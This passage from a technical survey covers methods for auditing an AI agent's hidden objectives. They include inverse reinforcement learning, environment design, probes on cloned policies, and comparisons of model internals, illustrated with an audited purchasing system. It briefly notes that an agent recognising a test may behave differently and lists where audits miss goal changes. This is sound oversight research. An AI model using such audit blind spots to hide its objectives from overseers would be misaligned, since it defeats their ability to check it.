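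An agent's behaviour can contradict the assumption that its reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, such a reward would give the agent the same odds of being in B next from either state, because it would be comparing the same two futures. The actual odds are about 2 to 1 from A and 5.4 to 1 from B, so no state-only reward fits.

Knowing which features make up the reward can help more. In another grid where a wall had made the reward unidentifiable, Shehab and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. The reward then became identifiable for all four placements of the landmarks that they tried, up to a constant in one and exactly in the other three. The result depends on the list of features being right, because the assumption excludes anything else the agent might value.

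In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider rewards that change over time, which increases the ambiguity because a different reward can apply at every step. They compare two ways of reducing it. The first assumes that the reward changes as rarely as possible. An algorithm starts at the end of the run and extends an interval backwards until no constant reward explains the policy, then begins a new interval. This provably finds a solution with the fewest changes. The second assumes that the rewards at all time steps are combinations of a few unknown features. A matrix with each time step's reward as a column then has low rank, and the method approximates the lowest-rank solution by minimising the sum of the matrix's singular values.

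The method based on rare changes needs a lot of data. In a 5-by-5 grid where the reward changed five times in 50 steps, it found all five changes when given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. With a million trajectories it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 it found only 1.1. It never found too many, because it selects the simplest explanation that fits the data. An auditor who used it on a short log could therefore miss a brief change of objective.

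The low-rank method predicted behaviour well in a new environment. It recovered a reward from the agent's exact policy in an open grid, and the policy which that reward implies in a grid with barriers was then scored on how well it predicted the agent there. It scored −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward (higher is better). An exact copy of the agent's open-grid policy scored −1.285. Rewards from two earlier methods predicted the agent less well than this copy did, scoring −1.324 and −1.355.

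### Choosing the environments

An observer who can choose environments need not wait for informative ones. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for perfectly optimal agents whose reward depends only on the state. They separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the reward's scale and the addition of a constant, from ambiguity that remains only because the observer has not tried the right environment. (They take optimality for granted, which excludes the minimising agent of the previous section.)

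An observer who can set the transitions freely needs very few environments. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. Each environment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure also finds the worst state.

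In every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there permanently and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the agent is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.3$, the state's reward is 70% of the way from the worst state's reward to the best state's. The observer finds the indifference point by repeatedly halving the range of possible $\alpha$, again for all states at once. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, the procedure takes about 21 environments, and this number grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

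Because real experimenters have less freedom, Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. In each round, their algorithm chose the maze expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The lowest error from a single maze was above 5. These figures assume that the observer sees the agent's whole policy in each maze, which a short log wouldn't provide.

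Later work reduces the demands on the observer. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh, a system acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration only when its choice surprises that person. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) selects environments in which acting on the wrong reward would produce poor results, so the demonstrator has to reveal more. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then choose those that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations, and the bound's rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

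### Observers who take part

The observer can also act in the agent's environment. In *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) trained an observer that could, for example, remove a block from a wall to open a new route. At the same time, the observer fitted a clone to the agent's behaviour, which included a vector summarising what the agent had done so far. The observer's reward at each step was the squared change in that vector, so it learned to take actions that made the agent change course.

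Training used a single fixed layout or input for most tasks. Shu and colleagues then tested the clone on each task in new situations without further training. The table gives its success rates.

| How the observer gathered behaviour | Passing a wall | Maze with doors | Construction | Sorting numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to probe | 71% | 36% | 43% | 82% |
| Random interventions | 13% | 0% | 23% | 80% |
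| Watching only | 11% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

In the sorting task, random interventions worked almost as well as trained ones, so variety alone explains most of the gain there. The observer was also rewarded for any change in the agent's behaviour, even if the change didn't help to distinguish one goal from another. Shu and colleagues assumed that the agent always reveals its intentions truthfully, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

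When the agent responds to other players, their behaviour is part of its environment. Suppose a poacher chooses between a northern and a southern site, gaining $v$ if the ranger is elsewhere and losing $c$ if the ranger is there. If the ranger splits patrols evenly, the sites have the same expected reward and the poacher chooses each half the time, whatever $v$ and $c$ are. If the ranger spends 90% of the time in the south, the expected reward is higher in the north by $0.8(v+c)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the poacher then goes north 83% of the time if $v$ and $c$ are both 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if both are 5.

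Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games, watching an agent play against one fixed opponent is not enough to plan well against that agent, even with unlimited data. In each round, their algorithm instead picks the opponent policy whose expected response carries the most information about the weights in the agent's reward. The loss from planning with the estimated reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ responses, and no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires a warm-up phase that can be very long if the agent's choices are nearly deterministic. In a simulation of ranger patrols, the algorithm roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that learned from equilibrium play supplied in advance.

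### Refitting the surrogate

All these methods require new behaviour from the agent itself. Putting a clone of the agent in the new environment is easier and needs no permission, but it can give the wrong reward. In the two-state example, a clone that receives only the current state as input will choose "move" in A 67% of the time whether or not the passage is open. If the observer treats this as the agent's response, they will infer the reward in the log-policy row of the table. This reward would appear to be identified up to a constant, but it would be wrong for an agent with either the original or the shaped reward.

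A clone that can detect the block might respond differently, but its response would reflect its inductive bias. If the surrogate is an inferred reward, its predictions would reflect the convention used to select that reward.

The observer should therefore record the agent in the new environment and refit the surrogate on both logs, with inputs that show which environment each step came from. The observer should do the same for the labelled agents used to train the detector. Otherwise the detector may respond to the extra environment rather than to the agent's objective.

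An auditor who cannot control the agent can still look for changes in its circumstances that occurred naturally. For example, the purchasing system's log may show that a supplier's website went down for a day, with a notice that the system could read. If the system kept submitting contracts that could not take effect, that would be evidence that it values signing contracts rather than having a cheap one in force.

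## Reading goals from the activations of a cloned policy

An observer can clone many agents with one neural network and train a probe to read their goals from its activations, instead of estimating a reward function. The network learns only to predict actions, without being told the agents' goals. It may still come to encode those goals, because an agent's goal helps predict its next action.

### Why predicting actions favours tracking goals

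Suppose that the agents in a population have various goals $g$, and that an agent with goal $g$ follows the policy $\pi_g$. A population surrogate receives the history $h$ of one agent and has to predict its next action. The best prediction averages over the goals, weighting each by its probability given the history:

$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_g P(g \mid h)\,\pi_g(a \mid h)$$

After each action, Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by the probability that an agent with that goal would have taken that action, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

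Suppose an agent seeks either doors or red objects, and that the two are equally likely at the outset. At each of several junctions, a door-seeker would go left with probability 0.9 and a red-seeker with probability 0.5. After three left turns, the probability that the agent seeks doors is $0.9^3/(0.9^3 + 0.5^3) = 0.729/0.854$, or about 0.85.

| Left turns so far | Probability that it seeks doors | Best prediction for another left turn |
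|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

If the agent then turned right, the probability of "doors" would fall to 0.54. A surrogate that ignored the history and always predicted 0.70 would have an average loss of 0.61 per junction, compared with 0.51 for one that knew the goal. Training lowers the loss, so it favours networks that use the history to narrow down the goal.

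A surrogate fitted to a single agent gains nothing by inferring the goal from the history if that goal never changes, because its weights can encode the resulting habits. Inferring the goal helps only if the agent changes goals, for instance by moving from one subgoal to the next. An auditor who has only the purchasing system's log therefore has less reason to expect a readable goal in a clone than one who can also use logs from similar systems with other goals.

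The argument also does not establish how the network does the tracking. In the example, a network that counts left and right turns can predict as well as one that computes the probability of each goal, because the counts determine the probabilities. A probe trained to output "doors" would work on either network.

### Belief states in transformers

The evidence that networks track such probabilities began with processes that have no goals at all. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence through a stack of layers, and its residual stream is the vector of activations that each layer reads and adds to. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. The observer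 sees only the symbols, so the best it can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state, known together as the belief state. If the row vector $\eta$ is the current belief state, then seeing symbol $x$ changes it to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving to state $j$ when in state $i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones used to make the new probabilities sum to 1. A fixed goal is the special case of a hidden state that never changes. The symbols are then the agent's actions, and the update is the same as in the junction example.

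One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues computed the correct belief state for every input and fitted a linear map to it from the transformer's 64 final activations. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the shape.

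Mess3 cannot show whether the network tracks hidden states or only next-symbol probabilities, because each is a linear function of the other. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a third determined by them, can distinguish these possibilities. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). But the whole pattern appeared only in the combined activations of all layers.

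Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts this second process perfectly without encoding the belief states linearly, so a linear probe can fail even on a network that represents all the information needed for prediction.

Large pretrained models do something similar with processes they first encounter in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting the activations with those for a different belief state moved the predictions towards that state, but inserting a random belief state did not. The researchers caution that the models may represent some other feature from which belief states happen to be decodable. They add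 that regression can find structure that isn't there, particularly when the target has few dimensions. This risk applies to decoding a goal with only two or four possible values.

The log may also record several agents that respond to each other. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from simple simulated agents that took turns, and found a separate belief state for each agent in a different part of the residual stream ($R^2$ of at least 0.992). Replacing the part for one agent changed the predictions almost exactly as it should. Leaving one agent's actions out of the data made the task harder. In one process, the ideal observer's belief state grew from 8 dimensions to about 22 because it no longer split into one part per agent. Similarly, a purchasing log without the suppliers' messages could make the system's goals hard to separate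 from the suppliers'. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any sequence of paired symbols can be described as the work of two interacting agents, so finding two separate parts in a surrogate does not prove there were two agents.

### Goals that the surrogate need not keep apart

According to Shai and colleagues, a network that predicts optimally needs to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different probabilities for the future. If two goals always produce the same actions in the training environments, the network can represent them identically without predicting any worse. It could therefore represent agents that seek the coin and agents that run to the right identically if it were trained on the original CoinRun levels.

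A surrogate need not represent the hidden variables that generated its training data. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that when a process has a more compact description than its ordinary hidden states, trained networks represent the compact one. If a few habits describe the agents' behaviour more compactly than their goals do, a surrogate may represent the habits rather than the goals.

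Real networks can also merge states that they should distinguish in theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models trained on the board game Othello, repeatedly adapted them to small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the board, and checked which boards the models treated alike. The models tended to group different boards together if they allowed the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues note that if several ways of grouping the inputs can be decoded from the activations, an ordinary probe can't show which one the model uses.

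*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies three reasons training can produce a feature at a given step: the feature helps to predict the next symbol, later steps use it, or other steps need the same feature and share the same weights. The first reason doesn't apply to a feature that is irrelevant to the next symbol. Accordingly, probes of the paper's Othello model did worse on squares that had no effect on the legal next moves.

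Whether the observer can read the goal from the activations may therefore depend on the step. In a corridor, door-seekers and red-seekers both walk straight on, so the surrogate can predict the next action without representing the goal. It can infer the goal from earlier steps when the agent reaches a junction, so a probe that fails in the corridor may succeed at the junction.

Even when a surrogate tracks a goal, it may represent the goal coarsely. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), the correct probability could take five values, but the networks' activations after the attention step distinguished only three cases: evidence for, evidence against, and a tie. A probe on such activations could not distinguish weak evidence from strong.

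### Training the probe

The observer first needs a label for each agent's goal at each recorded step. In a simulation, the experimenter assigns the goals and can record them. Real-world logs have no such labels, and Doering and colleagues point out that without them nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned a behavioural correlate of them.

The labels should also vary independently of the surroundings. If all the red-seekers were in small mazes, the probe could learn to read maze size instead. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) avoids this problem in a study of models that control robots. It keeps the scene the same but changes the instruction, for instance from picking up the ketchup to picking up the milk, and changes the label to match. A probe that only recognised the scene and output its usual task would then be wrong.

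Next, the observer freezes the surrogate, runs it on the recordings and saves its activations. Write $e_{t,l}$ for the activations at step $t$ after layer $l$. A linear probe multiplies them by a matrix $U_l$ to get a score for each goal, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(g \mid e_{t,l}) = \frac{\exp\big((U_l\,e_{t,l})_g\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big((U_l\,e_{t,l})_{g'}\big)}$$

Training adjusts $U_l$ to raise the probability of the correct label and keeps the surrogate's weights fixed. Since there is no theoretical basis for predicting which layer will contain the goal, the observer trains a probe for each layer and compares them. It is also best to report accuracy separately for early and late steps, because early steps provide less evidence about the goal.

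Neighbouring steps of one trajectory share a maze and a goal, so a probe tested on a random split of steps can score well by recognising trajectories. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) assigns whole episodes to either the training set or the test set. An auditor needs a stricter split by agent, because the agent under investigation will be new to the probe. The surrogate's training data should include the held-out agents' logs if and only if they include the log of the agent under investigation.

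Finally, the observer trains the same kind of probe on an untrained network with the surrogate's architecture and random weights. This network's activations still depend on the input, though in a scrambled form, so if the input contains cues that correlate with the label, a probe can find them. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the trained surrogate is evidence that learning to predict actions made the goal easier to read.

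### Chess players' ratings

An early example of this comparison concerns skill rather than goals. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in records of 16 million online chess games. The networks were given neither the rules nor any information about the players. But strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating a player's skill should help predict their moves.

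Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude guess would be close.

Karvonen then switched to a wider rating gap, using the probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe on each network, measured on 10,000 games that were not used to train the networks or the probes.

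| Network | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

Probes reached 90.5% accuracy on the trained network and 69.3% on the untrained one, so training accounts for about 21 percentage points, rather than the 40 suggested by a comparison with chance (50%). The untrained network's 69.3% must come from cues in the text of the games or from unequal numbers of strong and weak players. The probes on untrained networks also became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen calls peculiar and does not explain.

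Karvonen also tested whether the networks use the skill estimate. A "skill vector" is the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players minus the average in 2,000 games by weak players. Adding it to the 16-layer network's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector helped much more, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. This is probably because the network predicts weak moves after a weak opening, and the vector counteracts this.

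The skill probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill, which supported this explanation. But no player had chosen those opening moves, so the probe's output reflected how the moves looked and would have been wrong as a claim about who made them.

### Subgoals in clones of simulated agents

The most direct evidence about goals comes from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google, 2025), which cloned agents that had to visit coloured locations in a set order in two environments. One was a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls, placed at random in each episode. The other was a physics simulation in which a four-legged robot, the ant, walked between four coloured areas by controlling eight joints.

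In the grid, a subgoal was a fixed pair of colours, such as colour 0 and then colour 1. There were four such pairs, and each task was a sequence of three. Stepping on the wrong colour ended the episode. The recordings contained only the agent's observations and actions, with no rewards, subgoals or task names. The clone was a six-layer transformer trained to predict the next action. Some versions were also trained to predict the next observation, with a small weight on that part of the loss.

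Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the clone and trained linear probes to identify the current subgoal at every step. As a trajectory went on, the probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal, which is what the belief-state account predicts. An agent heading for red may take the same first steps as one heading for green, and only later moves show which goal it has.

Accuracy also depended on the layer. Averaged over ten clones, it rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. It stayed high through most of the later layers, but fell near the output in clones trained for more than 100,000 steps. This drop fits the findings of Shai and colleagues, since the last layer only has to determine the next action, and several subgoals may require the same action.

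An accuracy of 50% is lower than one would expect from the ambiguity of early moves. Once an agent has stepped on the first colour of a pair, its subgoal is certain. After it completes a pair, only two of the four pairs can come next in the training tasks. An observer who remembered the last coloured cell but ignored the direction of travel would be right 25%, 100%, 50%, 100%, 50% and 100% of the time on the six legs of a task. That averages 71% if the legs are equally long and the tasks equally common. So either the clones don't keep the subgoal available at every step, or they encode it in a way that a linear probe on one layer cannot fully decode.

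The comparison with an untrained network is also incomplete, because the least trained clone probed had already been through 16,000 training steps. The early layers partly substitute for an untrained network. The input to the first layer contains only the current observation, so the rise from 30% to 50% shows that later layers add something. But an untrained transformer would also mix in earlier observations, and could score above 30% without having learned anything.

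### Making the clone pursue a chosen subgoal

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether such representations affect the clone's actions by building a controller for each subgoal, a matrix $U$ that changes the activations at one layer from $e$ to $e + Ue$. They trained each controller on recordings labelled with the true subgoals, so that the frozen clone would predict the actions of an agent pursuing that subgoal.

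The test task in the grid was twice as long as any in the training data, and none of its transitions from one subgoal colour to the next had occurred in training. On its own, the clone completed such tasks about once in a million attempts, but it succeeded at a high rate when the researchers switched on the right controllers in the right order. Controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers translate the subgoal into individual actions. So even where a probe reads the goal well, changing the activations may not redirect behaviour.

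These controllers were trained using the labels, and a controller in the grid has about 8,000 adjustable parameters, so training could have added knowledge that the clone lacked. The success on new sequences and the dependence on the layer make it less likely that this fully explains the results.

A further experiment used no labels. A second network, the metacontroller, read the clone's activations over a whole trajectory and learned to generate controllers that improved the clone's predictions. It had to summarise each controller in a short code and decide when to switch to a new one. Its switches coincided almost perfectly with the real changes of subgoal. This worked only when the researchers first trained the clone to predict actions and then froze it. When they trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start.

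This suggests that an observer without labels could list the subgoals a clone distinguishes by inserting each code and watching where the clone goes. The codes are unreliable, though. Inserting a "go to blue" code partway through a run raised the rate at which the ant clone reached its target from 23% to 36%. For a move between two colours that never followed each other in training, inserting a code raised the rate from 10% to 24%.

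The results also depend on how the observer fits the clone. In the grid, longer training generally made the clones easier to control, as did a moderate amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Random errors in the agents' behaviour did little harm. Some clones trained with almost no weight on predicting the next observation never developed usable subgoals, although Kobayashi and colleagues suspect this is specific to their environment. A failed probe may therefore reflect how the clone was trained rather than an absence of goals in the agents.

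The interventions show that something in the clone steers it towards particular places, and that a simple change to its activations can control which one it heads for. That doesn't mean the agents contain anything similar. In the grid, the "agents" were a program that calculated shortest paths for whatever task the researchers gave it. Its goal was just a stored list of colours, and it had no activations that the clone's could resemble.

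The ant was a trained neural network, but its goals also came from outside. The researchers gave it an arrow for every cell of the grid, showing which way to go, and rewarded it for moving in that direction as well as for completing the task. It could have done well by following the arrow for the cell it was in, without representing the destination. The clone never saw the arrows, so it had to infer where the ant was heading from its movements. The clone may therefore have needed to represent "go to blue" to predict the ant, even if the ant could act without that representation.

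## Whether the surrogate computes as the agent does

Suppose a probe on the ant's clone outputs "going to blue", and the clone changes course when someone alters the activations the probe reads. This is good evidence that the clone represents blue as its destination. To conclude that the ant does too, the observer has to assume that systems which behave alike also compute alike. Cloning doesn't guarantee this, because the training loss compares only actions.

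The assumption that the surrogate computes as the agent does has some plausibility when both are neural networks, because similar training on similar inputs may lead them to similar solutions. It clearly fails for the grid clones in the previous section, where the "agent" was a program that calculated shortest paths.

### One function, many hidden layers

The simplest networks in which the assumption can fail have two layers and no non-linearity. Such a network computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, and its hidden activations are $h = W_1 x$. Suppose an agent at a junction always goes towards a door. The door is on the left ($x_1 = -1$) or the right ($x_1 = 1$), and a red box is independently on the left or right ($x_2 = \pm 1$). The agent's output is $x_1$, and at least two networks produce it:

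| Network | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | $x_1$ | 0 | Unit 1 |
| Mixed | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_2$ | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |

The two networks behave identically for every input, but a probe for the red box's position would be perfectly accurate on the mixed network and no better than chance on the lean one. If the agent is lean and its surrogate is mixed, the observer who probes the surrogate will wrongly conclude that the agent keeps track of red boxes. In the reverse case, the observer will miss that the agent keeps track of them.

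*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task in a network of this kind. The hidden layer can undergo any invertible linear transformation $M$, provided that the next layer undoes it. Replacing $W_1$ with $M W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 M^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. The hidden layer can also carry irrelevant inputs, as in the mixed network, if the output weights cancel them. This freedom let Braun and colleagues choose weights for which the hidden activations form an elephant when plotted. They also made the activations of a non-linear network that recognises handwritten digits resemble a picture of two elephants across 1,024 images, without changing its predicted label for any image in the training set.

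An invertible transformation removes no information, so a new linear probe can read whatever the old one could. But the old probe may no longer work. When Braun and colleagues moved a network at random through equivalent sets of weights, a linear decoder trained on the original hidden layer quickly became inaccurate.

If an observer fits a separate surrogate to each agent, starting from different random weights, the surrogates' hidden layers may encode the same variable in different ways. A probe trained on the surrogates of labelled agents could then fail on the surrogate of the unknown agent, even if that surrogate also encodes the variable. A population surrogate avoids this problem because it models all the agents with one network.

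Braun and colleagues prove that robustness to noise in the weights is enough to make networks' hidden layers similar, but that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs is. In the example, adding small independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight raises the mean squared error of the lean network by about $3\sigma^2$ and that of the mixed network by about $7\sigma^2$, so robustness to this noise favours the lean network. In the networks that best withstand such noise, the task determines how similar the hidden layer's representations of any two inputs are, so these networks' hidden layers differ only by rotations and reflections.

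Penalising large weights, which is common in training, also makes the similarities unique. An agent and a surrogate both trained this way may therefore be more alike than the elephants suggest. However, the weight penalty and the noise lead to different similarities unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. An auditor may also not know how the developers trained the agent.

### Recording the agent's interior

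He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims about a system's mechanism a finite experiment can establish, and at what cost. In each trial the experimenter takes some action $a$, such as presenting an input and recording the output. If the mechanism is $\theta$, the result has the probability distribution $P_\theta^a$. The information that the best experiment yields per trial is

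$$D^* = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big)$$

Here $w_a$ is the fraction of trials spent on action $a$, and $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms for which the claim is false. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one trial raises the log-odds of $\theta$ over $\theta'$. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that asserts false claims with probability at most $\alpha$ and is certain to assert this one eventually needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average.

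For the claim "this network keeps track of the red box", behavioural trials give $D^* = 0$, because the lean network produces the same outputs as the mixed one. More trials can't help test the claim, and neither can a surrogate fitted to their results.

Recording even a small part of an agent's interior can greatly help to determine whether a surrogate computes as the agent does. He and colleagues built a recurrent network of four noisy units, whose signals feed back into one another, and a chain in which signals travel only forwards. Both give the same distribution of outputs for every input at the moment of response. If the system is the recurrent network, recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in its favour after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

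An auditor might therefore learn more from a few recordings inside the system, if the supplier allows them, than from another year of logs. The figure of 17 trials assumes that there are only two candidate mechanisms and that the experimenter knows both exactly. More realistic claims usually need more trials. For example, He and colleagues tested 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, each stating that a small set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) carries the answer to a task. They established 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions on the models' internals.

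Incomplete recordings can leave a question as open as behaviour does. In one four-unit network, with a single unit left out, the integrated information, a measure of how far the network's parts work as a whole, could be anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits, where the maximum for a system of that size is 1.21. He and colleagues fitted surrogates to such networks. Even among the fits that predicted almost perfectly how the networks move from one internal state to the next, 1% gave a value for integrated information that was off by more than 20%. This measure jumps at certain parameter values, so a tiny error in the fit can change it greatly.

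Ordinary training also produces different mechanisms for the same behaviour. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer. A set qualified if replacing its activations with those from another sequence changed the output accordingly at least 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, 19 needed three and one needed four. Three language models from one family recalled countries' capitals almost perfectly, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model relied on two attention heads, while the smaller and larger models relied on three.

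Coarser claims about the surrogate are more likely to hold for the agent. "Two heads carry the answer" is false for two of the three siblings, but "a few heads carry the answer" is true for all of them. It is therefore safer to claim that the agent represents its destination somewhere than to claim where or how.

### Models that agree on the answer

Equivalent networks show what can go wrong, but not how much real models usually differ. Chlenski and colleagues measured the differences among eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Nobody had fitted these models to one another, so the results concern existing models used as surrogates.

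The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. The researchers recorded each model's log-odds of "yes" against "no", then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. The change shows how much the model's answer depended on that sentence. The table gives the median $r^2$ between pairs of models, where $r^2$ is the share of the variation in one model's results explained by a linear function of the other's.

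| Measurement | Median agreement ($r^2$) |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.45 |
| Effect of removing a single word | 0.17 |
| Attention to each sentence (open models only) | 0.90 |
| Size of the change in the final activations (open models only) | 0.84 |
| Direction of that change relative to "yes" and "no" (open models only) | 0.20 |

The last two rows help to explain the lower agreement about sentences. If removing a sentence changes the final activations by $\Delta z$, and $v$ is the direction in which the model reads off "yes" rather than "no", the log-odds change by

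$$\Delta \ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \lVert \Delta z \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

The models largely agree on how much removing a sentence disturbs these activations, but much less on whether the disturbance favours "yes" or "no".

Attention patterns are the most misleading of these measurements. Two open models look nearly the same if only their attention is compared, but one model's attention to a sentence explains only about 0.2% of the variation in how much that sentence affects another model's answer.

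The difference between 0.72 and 0.45 suggests that models often agree on an answer for different reasons, but much of that difference arises because the models get the same questions right. Median agreement is 0.50 for the log-odds and 0.43 for the effects of sentences among questions whose correct answer is "yes", and 0.41 and 0.43 among those whose correct answer is "no". Among questions that both models answer correctly, agreement is higher for the effects of sentences (more than 0.5) than for the log-odds (about 0.2). A high overall match in outputs is therefore weak evidence even that two models are confident about the same questions.

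The effect of removing a sentence is also part of the agent's behaviour, since the shortened passage is just another input. An observer who can query the agent can measure these effects and include them when fitting the surrogate, which should make the surrogate respond to removals more as the agent does. The auditor of the purchasing system can't do this because they have only a fixed log.

Ready-made surrogates are more reliable for some inputs than others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for guessing. For the remaining prompts, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help to identify the prompts for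 which its predictions were reliable.

### Circuits after distillation

In knowledge distillation, developers train a small "student" model to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". This resembles fitting a surrogate, although output probabilities contain more information than a log of actions. Researchers can compare the two models' circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task.

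In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with its six-layer student DistilGPT-2. The task was to continue a sequence of numbers embedded in other text. They disabled one attention head at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct next number fell.

| What the head does | Head in the teacher | Head in the student | Fall in the teacher | Fall in the student |
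|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Attends to the last number to find its successor | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

The student follows the same broad steps as the teacher but depends more heavily on each head. It has no counterpart to a teacher head that detects repeated items, and one of its later layers combines work that the teacher divides between two layers. A probe for the current number might succeed on both models, but an observer who used the student to judge how easily the teacher breaks would be badly wrong.

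In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied two other tasks in the same pair of models. One was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student gave later years a total probability of 0.75, compared with the teacher's 0.86. The student's head 1 in layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as the teacher's head 1 in layer 9, which compares the years (mean correlation 0.945).

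In the other task, the text describes two people going somewhere and one giving the other something, and the model must name the recipient at the end. The teacher was right 94.8% of the time and the student only 35.2%. Some of the teacher's attention heads copy the correct name, and none of the student's heads did this. The student lost the behaviour as well as the mechanism, so this result doesn't show different mechanisms producing the same behaviour. An observer could detect the problem by comparing the two models' outputs on this task, but not from the student's general fluency.

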